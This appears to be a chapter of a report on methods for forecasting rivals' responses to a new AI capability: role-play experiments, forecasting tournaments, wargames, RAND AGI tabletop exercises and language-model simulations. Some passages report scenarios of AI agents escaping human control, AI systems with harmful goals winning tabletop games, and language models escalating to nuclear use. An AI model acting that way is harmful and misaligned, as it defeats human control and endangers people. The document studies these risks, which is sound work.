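Students using unaided judgement read all of this material and picked the likeliest decision. Green sought forecasts from game-theory experts by e-mailing 558 people, mostly members of the Game Theory Society. The 21 who sent forecasts spent about 40 minutes on each conflict. The third method was simulated interaction, in which people take the parties' roles and act out the negotiation or conflict. Their decision serves as the forecast. Each student read one role and then the description of the conflict before meeting the other players, usually for 30 to 60 minutes.

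Across the first six conflicts, game theorists were right 37% of the time, students using unaided judgement 28%, and simulated interaction 64%. Other researchers suggested that game theorists might do better on other types of conflict. Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, therefore added three conflicts of kinds that game theorists had tried to predict, and dropped one of the original six. The percentages of correct forecasts were:

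| Conflict | Guessing | Unaided students | Game theorists | Simulated interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists demand government support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players and team owners split revenue | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| An appliance maker wants to sell through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| One telephone company tries to buy another | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Managers of a steel company argue over new plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
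| An employee disputes her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria dispute river water | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses strike over pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

The 23 game theorists made 101 forecasts between them and did no better than the students. The more experienced ones were no more accurate than the rest. This would have surprised most people. Before giving talks on the subject, Green and his colleague J. Scott Armstrong asked 77 academics, managers and others how accurate they expected each method to be. The median answers were 50% for game theorists, 40% for simulated interaction and 30% for novices.

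The working paper *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004) includes one more forecast by game theorists and three more by unaided students, and gives the students' figure as 32%. The differences are too small to matter.

### One conflict from start to score

In 1975 Syria was filling the reservoir behind a new dam on the Euphrates, and less water was reaching Iraq, which depended almost entirely on the river. Both countries massed troops on the border. Iraq threatened to bomb the dam, and Saudi Arabia called the two sides together.

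Green wrote his description mainly from a news digest of the time, changed the names (Syria became "Midistan") and had three experts review it. Participants chose from three outcomes: Iraq would declare war, Iraq would bomb the dam, or Syria would voluntarily release more water. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

In the real dispute, Syria released more water. Nine of the ten groups of students who acted out the dispute, a method called simulated interaction, reached the same outcome. Six of the eight game theorists predicted it, as did about half of the 35 students who only read the description.

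Even this clear result depended on a judgement about which option was correct. When Green asked five people to rate how well each option matched the real outcome, most gave no option full marks. One objected that the "correct" option implied Iraq would get enough water, which the agreement did not say.

Running several simulations of the same conflict helps considerably. The most common outcome in simulated interaction was correct for seven of the eight conflicts, compared with three for the game theorists' most common forecast. Simulated interaction missed the artists' protest, in which the government gave in completely, while most of the role-players settled on something slightly short of that.

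The less common outcomes of role-play can also be useful. Armstrong once used role-play to forecast a royalty negotiation between a forecasting institute and its publisher. The two sides cancelled their contract in 42% of the simulations, while unaided judges put the chance at 12%. The most common simulated outcome was wrong, because the real negotiation did end in cancellation, but anyone who had seen the 42% figure would have had good reason to prepare for it.

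### Imagining the other side's position

Organisations seldom run simulations like these. More often, they ask an analyst to imagine being the rival. In *Role Thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2011) tested this method on nine conflicts. They asked 27 students at a naval postgraduate school, whom they counted as experts, and 103 undergraduates to think about how each party would see the situation before forecasting its decision. The naval students were right 31% of the time and the undergraduates 33%, compared with 28% for guessing and 60% for simulated interaction on the same conflicts.

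Mirror-imaging could explain part of this, although the undergraduates who played the roles knew no more about the parties than those who imagined them. Role-players each had only one side to argue for, and earlier experiments had shown that people make different forecasts from the same figures depending on whether they play a cost analyst or a sales analyst. They also had to respond to offers and refusals as they came. A person working alone has to guess the whole sequence, and an early wrong guess makes the later guesses less reliable. Green and Armstrong think that simulated interaction works because it is more realistic, but their experiments do not show which part of the realism matters.

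For a developer, the finding casts doubt on the very common exercise of asking colleagues, "What would you do if you were Developer B?" Even if ten colleagues agree, their answers may be no better than a guess.

### Structured analogies

Simulated interaction needs a lot of people. Structured analogies is a less demanding method that builds on the comparisons experts already make. According to *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, each expert lists as many similar past cases as they can, rates how similar each one is to the present case, and says which possible outcome each one points to. An administrator then turns the answers into a forecast, so the experts cannot simply pick the analogy that supports their first impression.

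Green's doctoral thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* (2003), found that forecasts made using structured analogies were right 45% of the time. The published study, *Structured analogies for forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2007), reported 46%, compared with 32% for experts using unaided judgement on the same eight conflicts. Experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one were right 60% of the time, about the same as forecasts from simulated interaction.

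Few people could meet that condition for a new AI capability. An expert on the cyber model might list Window, a rival's release of an earlier model and the sale of commercial spyware, but very few people have worked on any of these. The method should suit familiar questions better, such as whether a competitor will cut prices after a launch, because many managers have experienced several price cuts.

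### How far to trust the results

Simulated interaction was more accurate than the game theorists in all eight conflicts. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of this happening would be 1 in 256. The result is strong evidence that the methods differ in accuracy on conflicts like these, but weak evidence that simulated interaction would be right 62% of the time on other conflicts, because its accuracy ranged from 29% to 90% and the 105 simulations covered only eight conflicts.

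The experiments tested game theorists more than game theory, because Green did not require formal models and found no evidence that anyone had built one. Five economics students who had taken courses in game theory read the experts' explanations from the first study and rated how far the experts had applied game theory, giving an average of 2.2 out of 10. An expert who spent a month modelling one conflict might do better than one who spent 40 minutes on it.

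The multiple-choice format made the task easier. For six of the eight conflicts, Green or Armstrong wrote the options after the conflict had ended. Someone forecasting a live dispute has to write them without knowing the outcome and may leave out what actually happens. If British planners in 1942 had asked students to choose between "Germany copies Window soon" and "Germany copies Window late", the students could not have predicted Germany's new night-fighter radar, however many simulations they ran.

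The scoring also involved some discretion. One option in the supermarket dispute covered two of the others. Green first counted it as correct and later as half correct, which lowered the game theorists' score on that conflict from 31% to 23%. But when five raters marked every option from 0 to 10 for how useful it would have been as a forecast, simulated interaction still scored higher, averaging 6.6 against 4.3 for the game theorists. Random choices would have averaged 4.1.

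The conflict that Green dropped after the first study matters more. In it, the board of a drug company had to decide what to do about a harmful product, and nobody played the customers. It was the only conflict in which game theorists did better than role-players, with 84% of their forecasts correct against 76%. *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* (J. Scott Armstrong, 2002) argued for leaving it out because the parties did not interact. (This is not the Armstrong who modelled races to build powerful AI.) Armstrong had proposed this limit on the method before Green's study appeared, so he did not invent it to save the result. Without that conflict, the game theorists' score in the first study fell from 37% to 28%, the same as guessing.

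This limit is a problem for using simulated interaction to forecast what AI competitors will do. Nurses and hospital managers bargain face to face, but a competitor usually decides in private whether to match a launch, so its decision may be closer to the drug company's. The steel company's managers also decided among themselves, and simulated interaction predicted their decision fairly well, perhaps because they disagreed with one another. The method may therefore work on a competitor whose research, safety and sales departments want different things, if the players take those roles rather than playing "Developer B" as one person.

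Armstrong was not a neutral judge. Most of the conflicts in the first study came from his own earlier experiments. With the editor's permission, he told Green that the journal would accept the paper if Green responded reasonably to any substantive concerns from reviewers. In an article for Knowledge at Wharton after the September 2001 attacks, he recommended role-playing as the most accurate way to forecast how other countries would respond to the war on terrorism. He argues that any bias in the study favoured the game theorists, who had volunteered and knew Green would publish their names, while many of the students just happened to be in class that day. He still wanted someone who believed in game theory to repeat the experiments.

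Nobody outside this small group seems to have tested simulated interaction as a way of forecasting decisions. Önkal, Sayım and Lawrence tested role-playing in 2012, but for sales forecasts. Outside the group, Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues tested structured analogies in *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events* (2014) and found that the method improved accuracy by an average of 8.4% over unaided judgement. The task was to forecast the impact of unusual events rather than to choose between possible decisions, so this figure is not directly comparable with Green and Armstrong's, but it suggests a modest benefit.

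None of the conflicts was about a new military technology, and only one, a dispute about a dam, was between states. In an INFORMS press release, *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, Green still gave the West's response to Iran's nuclear ambitions as an example of the same sort of forecasting problem. He may be right, but the dam dispute is the only evidence for the comparison.

Simulated interaction is cheap enough to try before a launch. Green estimated that ten simulations would cost about as much as 50 hours of an expert's time, including a week to write the description. A developer could run ten in which A releases the cyber model and ten in which A withholds it. But if the simulated B matches A 80% of the time after a release and 70% of the time otherwise, the developer could easily miss that true difference of 10 percentage points, because with ten simulations of each,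 chance alone would typically move the observed difference by about 19 points. The developer would have a fair chance of noticing a difference of 40 points, the size that decided the worked example.

### Forecasting tournaments

Green's participants each chose one outcome. In a forecasting tournament, people instead give probabilities for future events, and the organisers score them once the answers are known, usually with the Brier score, where lower is better. This score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

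Take the first section's forecast that there is an 80% chance that Developer B will match A by 1 September. If B does, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If B does not, it is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. (Some tournaments add up the errors for both outcomes, which doubles every score.)

Forecasters get their best expected score under this rule by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes an event is 80% likely and says so can expect an average score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Saying 100% instead would raise the expected score to 0.20, which is worse.

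The best-known forecasting tournament was run by IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, which had university teams compete on hundreds of geopolitical questions from 2011 to 2015. The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won using volunteer forecasters. Some forecasters were consistently better than others, and the top 2%, whom the project called superforecasters, mostly stayed good in later years. Brief training, teamwork and giving more weight to the best forecasters all improved accuracy. These results are much more encouraging than Green's for unaided judgement, but the tasks differed. Tournament forecasters could look up the news and revise their forecasts, and on many questions they could do well by expecting little to change. Green's participants had to forecast a decision that someone in a dispute was about to make.

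Most tournament questions also closed within a year. In an earlier study of 284 experts, Tetlock found their longer-range political forecasts did little better than simple rules, such as assuming that present trends would continue. A forecast of whether a competitor will release a model by September is therefore better supported by this evidence than a forecast of how China's military will have adapted by 2035.

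AI systems now make such forecasts too. In 2025, superforecasters still beat the best language models on ForecastBench, a Forecasting Research Institute test that uses questions whose answers nobody yet knows. The gap was narrowing, and the institute projected that the models would catch up around late 2026. Developers have since released much stronger models, so the 2025 ranking may already be out of date. Questions about a rival's response make up a small part of any general test, so an overall score is weak evidence of how well a model answers them. AI forecasters do have a clear advantage in secrecy, because a developer can describe an unreleased capability to a model on its own computers without revealing it to twenty outside specialists.

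### Which response assumptions make good questions

A forecasting tournament question must be about an event that everyone can agree has or has not happened by a given date. Some assumptions about how rivals will respond fit this format well, while others hardly fit it at all.

| Assumption | A question that organisers could score | What the answer would miss |
|---|---|---|
| A competitor will copy the model | Will B sell access to a model with at least A's score on a named test by 1 September? | A model that B keeps in house |
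| An ally will turn elsewhere | Will the ally's government sign a contract with a supplier from another named country within a year? | Private talks |
| A rival will sabotage the project | Will A's government publicly blame State X for an attack on A's data centres within a year? | Attacks that nobody detects or announces |
| An adversary will be deterred | Will State X cut power or water to civilians in A by cyberattack within a year? | Whether X would have attacked anyway |
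| An adversary will see the model as defensive | None | What its leaders privately think |

Questions about whether rivals will copy the capability work best, because companies advertise what they sell and the outcome is easy to check. It is harder to find out whether a rival took preventive action, since a saboteur tries to stay hidden and the victim may not want to admit the damage. The deterrence question is easy to score, but it would take a great many like it to tell which of two forecasters is better. If one gives State X a 5% chance of attacking within a year, the other gives it 7%, and no attack happens, their Brier scores are 0.0025 and 0.0049.

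A developer that wants to compare release with restraint needs a forecast for each choice, but it can only check the forecast for the choice it makes. Even accurate forecasts can mislead it. Suppose B is equally likely to be close behind A or far behind, and will match A with 90% probability if it is close and 30% if it is far behind, whatever A does. If A releases only when it has learned that B is close, good forecasters who know this will forecast a 90% chance that B matches A if A releases and a 30% chance if A holds back. With the payoffs in the worked example, that 60-point gap would lead A to hold back, even though its choice has no effect on B and releasing would be better.

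A can reduce the problem by telling the forecasters what it knows about B before they answer, though this sacrifices some secrecy. For small decisions, such as whether to announce a minor feature this week or next month, A could also choose by coin toss. It could then use B's reactions to a series of such announcements to check whether the forecasters can distinguish the effect of A's choice from the reasons behind it.

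## Wargames and tabletop exercises with human players

Long before Green had students act out conflicts, armed forces were doing so, including the Prussian army, which tested its tactics in the nineteenth century with an early wargame called Kriegsspiel. In a wargame, people play the parties to a conflict, and their decisions change what happens next. In a tabletop exercise, people discuss a scenario or decide how to respond to it, but the organisers have scripted much of what happens. Many exercises about AI are tabletop exercises, although their organisers often call them games.

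Wargames and tabletop exercises resemble simulated interaction, a role-playing method that predicted about 62% of decisions correctly in Green's experiments. They can't be expected to be as accurate, because Green's role-players acted out real disputes, whereas the organisers of a wargame usually invent the crisis and decide the result of every move. The organisers may not even intend the ending as a forecast.

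### How a game runs

Between 1962 and 1967 the Pentagon ran ten wargames about Southeast Asia, the SIGMA games. The Hoover Institution's *To War or Not to War* (2024), a panel discussion among historians, describes their procedure.

The organisers wrote a crisis scenario and divided the players into teams. In the first SIGMA game of 1964, held in April, a blue team played the United States and South Vietnam. A red team played North Vietnam and the Viet Cong, the communist fighters in the South, and a yellow team played China. According to the catalogue entry for the Hoover Institution's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report*, each team had about 15 players.

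In each round, called a move, every team chose its side's military and political actions and sent a message listing them. A control team of experts then decided what the actions had led to (adjudication), updated the scenario and asked for the next move. SIGMA used free adjudication, meaning the control team relied on its own judgement instead of fixed rules. A game usually covered two to four months of imagined time and ended with a debrief in which all the players discussed what had happened.

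Only part of a wargame is evidence about how a rival will respond. Suppose the blue team bombs a supply route. The control team decides how many lorries the bombs destroy, and the red team decides whether the loss is a reason to give up the war. The red team's decision is a forecast of the rival's response, but the number of lorries is the control team's estimate. If that estimate is badly wrong, the red team will be responding to a situation that could not arise.

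### What the 1964 games got right

In 1964, American officials were considering a sustained bombing campaign against North Vietnam. They assumed that its government would stop supporting the war in the South rather than lose its industry. Walt Rostow, the State Department's head of policy planning, ordered a study, including a wargame, to examine this assumption. The Los Angeles Times' *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam* (1985) describes the study, drawing on the account of Robert Johnson, the official who led it.

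The game took place in late summer and was apparently the second SIGMA game of that year. General Earle Wheeler, one of the most senior American officers, led the team that played North Vietnam. His team responded to the bombing by sending more troops south. When the game ended, the Americans were still bombing and South Vietnam was worse off than ever. The April game had also gone badly. According to a Hoover Institution talk, it pointed to a war lasting years, with more than 500,000 American troops in the region.

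| In the games | In the war | Whose behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| North Vietnam answers bombing by sending more troops south | It sent many more, though some had left before the sustained bombing began | North Vietnam's |
| A major American bombing campaign begins in early spring 1965 | It began on 2 March 1965 | The United States' |
| US Marines land at Da Nang on 26 February 1965 | They landed on 8 March | The United States' |
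| More than 500,000 American troops deploy | The total passed 500,000 in 1968 | The United States' |
| Americans protest against the war in large numbers | They did | The American public's |

The match in dates is striking, but most of these forecasts are about American actions, and the players were American officials. According to The New York Times's summary of the Pentagon Papers, a secret official history, the administration began planning for open war in the spring of 1964. Any players who knew of a plan to bomb would have been able to forecast the bombing quite well.

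The one remaining forecast about the rival was correct and contradicted the policy, so it deserves credit, but it's hard to say how much of that credit belongs to the game. Johnson's committee had doubted from the start that bombing would work, and government intelligence analysts doubted it too. Wheeler made clear that he would not have given in if he were a North Vietnamese commander. This was mirror-imaging, and it happened to give the right answer. North Vietnam had also started sending regular army units south late in 1964, before the sustained bombing, so some of the later build-up would probably have happened without the bombing.

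Several players took the result seriously. George Ball, the under-secretary of state, asked his superior why the government was considering air attacks when a recent wargame had shown that they would not work. But General Curtis LeMay, the head of the air force, complained that the game's adjudication gave too little weight to air power. Replaying the game with heavier bomb damage could have shown whether this mattered. Defense Secretary McNamara thought the games put human emotions ahead of rational calculations of damage. His objection is weaker, because damage figures alone are not enough to predict what a government will tolerate, as the failure of Holtzendorff's tonnage figures had shown in 1917.

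It isn't clear whether President Johnson saw the results. Robert Johnson believed that the president probably had. Schneider and Ganz (2024), in *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam*, found no evidence that the results went further than McNamara. Seeing them might not have changed the president's mind. The committee had no better strategy to offer, and policymakers thought that a negotiated settlement would soon lead to a communist takeover. A correct forecast that one option will fail is not enough to change a decision if the other options look just as bad.

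### RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises

RAND runs a series of exercises in which players face a crisis involving advanced AI. RAND's Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, and RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now claims to have run hundreds of simulations in total.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which 10 to 16 people meet for two hours. In most of the published exercises, participants play the president's senior national security advisers, while a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and leads the discussion. An expert briefs them on the crisis, and they discuss what the president should do. In a second turn, the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and they discuss it again. RAND writes the scenario beforehand, so these are tabletop exercises.

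*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a scenario about a Chinese crash programme. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers a Chinese campaign to exploit American unrest. The newsletter article *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* summarises RAND's report on the Cyber Surprise scenario.

| Scenario | Runs | Players | Scripted events |
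|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 6, published October 2025 | Included experienced policymakers | China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months; an American company then says it has AGI and asks for government support |
| Cyber Surprise | 6, in 2025 | RAND analysts, outside experts and some former senior officials | A Chinese AI system closes the security flaws that American spies were using; cyberattacks then hit the United States and Taiwan |
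| Robot Insurgency | 4, starting in spring 2025 | 17 current or former officials and 33 analysts | An unexplained cyberattack kills 26 people in Los Angeles; the attackers turn out to be AI agents that nobody controls |
| Societal Warfare | 7, June 2025 to April 2026 | Former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers | China spreads propaganda about AI and jobs, then attacks AI infrastructure |

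Nobody played China in any of these exercises. They show how some Americans think their government should respond to a Chinese capability or a crisis, but not how China would respond to an American capability.

Cyber Surprise is the closest to the cyber model. In it, a Chinese system finds and repairs software flaws, and the United States starts to lose its long-held access to Chinese networks. Many players wanted to sabotage the system or use their remaining access before it disappeared. Some suggested stealing the model.

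With the countries reversed, the start of this scenario would look much like a restricted release. Developer A gives its model to American banks and power companies, they repair their software, and State X can no longer get into their networks. A may well think of this as purely defensive. Many American players did not accept Chinese repairs calmly, although the cyberattacks later in the scenario may partly explain why. This gives A a good reason to check its assumption that X would see the release as harmless, though it would be mirror-imaging to conclude that X would also consider sabotage.

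In Two Moonshots, players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage recommended more aggressive action. Those who worried more about safety would have given up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China. All the players had read the same script, so a foreign government trying to predict Washington's response would have to know which of these beliefs the president's advisers held.

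The responses in Robot Insurgency depended on who the players thought was behind the attack. If they blamed China, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prepare for a Chinese move against Taiwan. If they blamed an AI that had escaped human control, they wanted to work closely with China to stop it from spreading, and they couldn't do both. An assumption about how another government will respond to a covert act therefore has to specify whom that government will blame, as well as what it will do.

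Players in Societal Warfare concluded that hostile propaganda works because people already distrust the government and AI companies, rather than because it is convincing. No player was the target of any propaganda. RAND had written a scenario in which China exploited existing grievances, and the players accepted it and explained why it might happen. Their explanation may be right, but a survey of people who had seen such propaganda would be a much better test.

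Similar exercises can produce better evidence about allies. In Shamir, van Soest and colleagues' (2026) *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, senior officials from Germany, the Netherlands and France played members of a cabinet dealing with an AI incident, in three sessions of 15 to 20 officials each. Officials like these would help decide how their governments responded to a real incident, so there is less danger of mirror-imaging. An American developer could use the same format to ask such officials what they would do if it gave its cyber model to American banks but not to banks in their own countries.

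### Games in which someone plays China

Intelligence Rising, a game that academics began developing in 2018, has players on every side. They take the roles of the American and Chinese governments and of companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, competing to develop AI powerful enough to transform society. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours.

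Many of the recurring patterns are responses to a rival's progress. Players stole model weights or research secrets in almost every game. Companies usually sided with their own country's government. They told governments that safety was important to them but often neglected it internally. Several teams often reached the most powerful AI at about the same time. When one bloc was about to win, the other often used military force to stop it from deploying its AI. Good outcomes almost always required rivals to cooperate, but teams that signed agreements often cheated on them.

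Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) overstated the evidence when it reported that the project validated fears about runaway competition. Gruetzemacher and colleagues based their conclusions on what the three lead facilitators remembered when an independent specialist questioned them, so their "often" is an impression, not a count. The game is also partly meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, and its designers built it around a race. In one version of the rules, a team wins either by safely developing transformative AI or by staying far enough ahead of everyone else in military power, influence, cyber power or money. The designers have therefore chosen the payoffs, in the last section's terms, and players have to ignore the instructions to settle for second place.

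Patterns that the rules did not require are more interesting. For example, players usually did not form alliances across national lines, although the rules allowed it. Even this may only be because they had read the same articles about competition between the United States and China.

The facilitators also noticed that American players found it hard to switch from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other, even though they had lived under presidents of both. Someone who has never worked in Chinese politics would presumably find it much harder to play a Chinese leader convincingly.

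The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, held about 25 tabletop exercises while writing *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario about the arrival of superintelligence. Participants play the American and Chinese governments, the leading AI companies and others, and one participant plays the AI systems, drawing their goals at random from a list that includes harmful ones. In one game, a cautious and capable American government led an international pause, and humans kept control easily. China made a counterproposal, but even trading partners such as Brazil would not support it because they were afraid to oppose the United States. In another game, China had the cautious and capable government, but it had nothing to offer an American government that was ahead and did not want a deal, and the AI systems won easily.

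The contrast suggests that it matters which country proposes a pause. But the games may have differed in other ways, including the goals the AI player happened to draw. The organisers had also told China's player to be unusually worried and competent, so the game was about what such a government could achieve. The player's moves are weak evidence of what the actual Chinese government would do.

RAND has two games about how states respond to each other. *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes one in which national leaders cope with AGI amid economic, military and cultural problems. *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) describes Breakwater, which is about when either side might use cyberattacks or military force to slow the other's AI programme, the central question in the dispute over mutual assured AI malfunction. RAND calls the results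 of the early games initial observations and hypotheses, which is reasonable because any finding about Chinese preventive action depends on how well the players represent China.

The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) describes a wargame about a crisis over Taiwan in which Americans played China. The China team backed down against a human American team that seemed ready to fight. Against an AI system that signalled it wanted to avoid confrontation, they attacked two islands that Taiwan holds, in preparation for an invasion. This seems to support the deterrence model, in which a rival takes restraint for weakness. However, each version was played only once, and the National Security Institute warns that the China team may have been mirror-imaging. The players may simply have done what Americans expect China to do when the United States looks weak.

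Developers have the same problem when they wargame competitors' responses. Anyone can play Developer B, but few people know how B decides when to launch. Former employees of B are the obvious people to ask, though they may have promised confidentiality, and their knowledge goes out of date quickly.

### Randomised wargames

An ordinary wargame follows only one course of events, so some researchers run many games that are identical except for one feature. If they assign teams to versions at random and the results differ by more than chance would explain, that feature must be the cause.

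Erik Lin-Greenberg's *Wargame of Drones* (2022) put national security professionals in a crisis in which the other side shot down one of their aircraft, which had a crew in some games and was a drone in others. Players who had lost a drone were less inclined to escalate. Because only a small number of groups can play such a game, Lin-Greenberg also ran a survey experiment, which had similar results.

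The result fits a well-known case from June 2019, when Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The games isolate the effect of having a crew on board, at least for these players in this scenario, but they do not show how often states would escalate in real crises or whether Chinese or Russian officers would make the same distinction.

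*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), by Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer, describes the International Crisis War Game, which had 580 players. Each team led a fictional nuclear-armed country in a crisis with another one. The game's four versions varied in whether the team had a secret way to disable the rival's nuclear command system by cyberattack, and whether its own system had the same kind of weakness.

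The researchers found no immediate pressure on teams that doubted their own command system to use their nuclear weapons before they lost them, although many strategists had feared this. The greater danger came from teams that had a cyber weapon and trusted it too much, because they planned more aggressive attacks on the rival's nuclear forces. Teams with a weakness in their command system were more willing to let lower-ranking commanders or machines launch nuclear weapons, which makes an accidental launch more likely. The players in Cyber Surprise, who wanted to use their access to Chinese networks before it disappeared, were in a similar position to the teams with a cyber weapon.

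Even a sample of 580 players is smaller than it sounds, because the players on a team talk to each other and reach one decision, so each team counts as one observation. With five players per team, there would be 116 teams, 58 with the cyber weapon and 58 without. That comparison would reliably detect a difference of about 25 percentage points but would often miss a smaller one. The researchers call their design quasi-experimental, which is a reason for a little more caution about cause and effect.

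A developer could use this design to estimate the two probabilities in the worked example. Half the teams playing Developer B would learn that A had released the cyber model, and the other half that A had withheld it. If the true probabilities of B matching A were 80% and 70%, the developer would need about 290 teams in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. With five players to a team, that is 2,900 people, all of whom would have to know about the model. Detecting a 40-point difference, such as 80% against 40%, would take fewer than 25 teams in each group. The developer could probably recruit that many people, but perhaps not that many who know much about B.

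### Pressure to act

Players usually act rather than wait. The script makes the crisis worse halfway through, a staff paper lists possible actions, and waiting would leave players with nothing to discuss in a two-hour exercise. A real president can wait a week to see whether a Chinese programme comes to anything. Players also don't suffer the consequences of their choices. Wheeler, who played North Vietnam, could fight on without losing any real factories.

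This makes it hard to judge how seriously to take the sabotage that players recommended in Cyber Surprise. The pressure doesn't always push players into the most extreme action, since teams in the International Crisis War Game did not rush to use nuclear weapons. Organisers could measure the pressure by writing some scripts in which the rival's programme quietly fails, and checking whether players attack before they find out.

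More runs would help with small samples if RAND counted what the players recommended, though they would not remove the pressure. RAND's reports mostly describe what "participants" or "many participants" said. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten exercises about an AI-generated virus, with 119 participants in total. Players may just agree with a former deputy secretary who has already spoken, but if all of them had written down their preferred response before the discussion started, RAND would have had 119 fairly independent answers to count.

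### Finding what nobody had thought of

Defenders of wargames can accept most of these objections because they value games mainly for purposes other than forecasting. Girven writes that RAND's exercises aim for preparedness, not prediction. Schelling, who helped run wargames during the Cold War, observed that even a very imaginative person cannot list the things that would never occur to them. Games help with this because an opponent can make moves that a player would never have thought of.

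Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the Second World War, said that the Naval War College had gamed the war so thoroughly that nothing surprised him except the kamikaze attacks. This is good evidence that the games prepared officers for a wide range of events, but not that the games forecast the war. If officers play a hundred games and each goes differently, one will probably resemble the war, but nobody can tell beforehand which one.

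Wargames can produce a wider range of possible responses than some other methods. Green's participants, for example, could only choose from a list that someone else had written. In 1942, British planners worried that Germany would copy Window. If they had told an officer to play the head of German air defence and shoot down bombers without working radar, the officer might have asked for a radar on another wavelength or sent day fighters over the burning city. One such suggestion would have been enough to put countermeasures on the planners' list of possible responses, even if the player had no idea how likely they were.

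A developer could therefore run a few wargames early and collect every response the players think of. It could then ask forecasters for the probability of each one rather than infer it from the games, because forecasts can be scored for accuracy.

The debrief can also produce a second list, of assumptions that nobody had noticed. Players ask questions that the scenario does not answer, and the control team has to make up an answer. In a game about the cyber model, the team playing Developer B might first ask how far its own model is from being ready. If the control team says two months, B may rush out a release, and if it says ten, B may ask the government for help or try to buy access. The developer would then know to find out how far behind B is before relying on any forecast of B's response.

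## Language models that play the rival

A developer that can't recruit 2,900 people to play Developer B can have a language model play it hundreds of times in a few hours. GPT-4 played the American side in the National Security Institute's 2024 Taiwan game. Since then, models have played Russia and several fictional nuclear powers, and some have also acted as referee.

The researchers first write a prompt (the model's instructions) that names the state the model will play and describes that state's history and aims. On each turn, a program sends the model an account of what has happened and a request for its next move, which the model either picks from a list or writes in its own words. A person, a set of rules or another model then determines the outcome, which goes into the next turn's prompt.

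*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) reports an early test in which language models played countries. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025), a single model played all eight countries in each game, choosing from 27 actions over 14 simulated days. Five models each played ten games from each of three starting points: a calm world, an invasion and a cyberattack. All five escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Stanford HAI, a university AI institute, reports that the most escalatory model was the only one trained without reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people score a model's answers and the model learns to give the ones they prefer.

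*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Kenneth Payne of King's College London, the models were much more aggressive than the experts, reacted strongly to the framing of the scenario, and could not represent meaningful differences between opponents. The US military had a similar problem decades earlier when it tried replacing human players with computer models, which led to more "rational" play but also more nuclear use. Developers have long since replaced the language models tested in both 2024 studies, so the results are weak evidence of how current models behave.

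Planners still have good reasons to want such games. Experts on a rival are scarce and expensive, whereas a model can replay the same crisis as often as planners want, with one detail changed each time. Simulated players, like AI forecasters, also let a developer keep the new capability secret.

Extra runs reduce random error but do not correct bias in the simulation. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) compare this to a butcher who rests a thumb on the scale and gets the wrong weight even after weighing the steak a hundred times. Suppose a developer runs a thousand games in which A releases the cyber model and a thousand in which A withholds it, and the simulated B matches A in 95% of the first set and 93% of the second. Chance would typically move that two-point gap by only about one point. But if the real probabilities are 80% and 30%, the true gap is 50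 points. With the payoffs in the worked example, A would then release the model when it should have held back.

### An AI Russia in the Arctic

George Mason University's National Security Institute ran a second game in November 2025, this time with the AI as the adversary. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes how 15 NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives played against ChatGPT, which took the role of Russia. In the scenario, Russia anchors a drilling platform in Norway's economic zone near the Arctic islands of Svalbard, with a naval escort. The game's five turns covered about 24 hours of the crisis.

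Before each move, the prompt required the model to weigh Russia's priorities, the influence of its main institutions and the risk of escalation, and then make a single national decision. A scoring formula penalised moves that risked NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval or instability at home.

When Norway tried to board the platform, the simulated Russia blocked the approach with armed coast guard vessels and protested to the UN Security Council. It also banned exports of Arctic crude oil, released staged footage portraying the boarding as aggression, and began underwater operations that it could deny. The attachés and outside specialists on Russia recognised this mixture of legal claims, economic pressure and deniable force as realistic.

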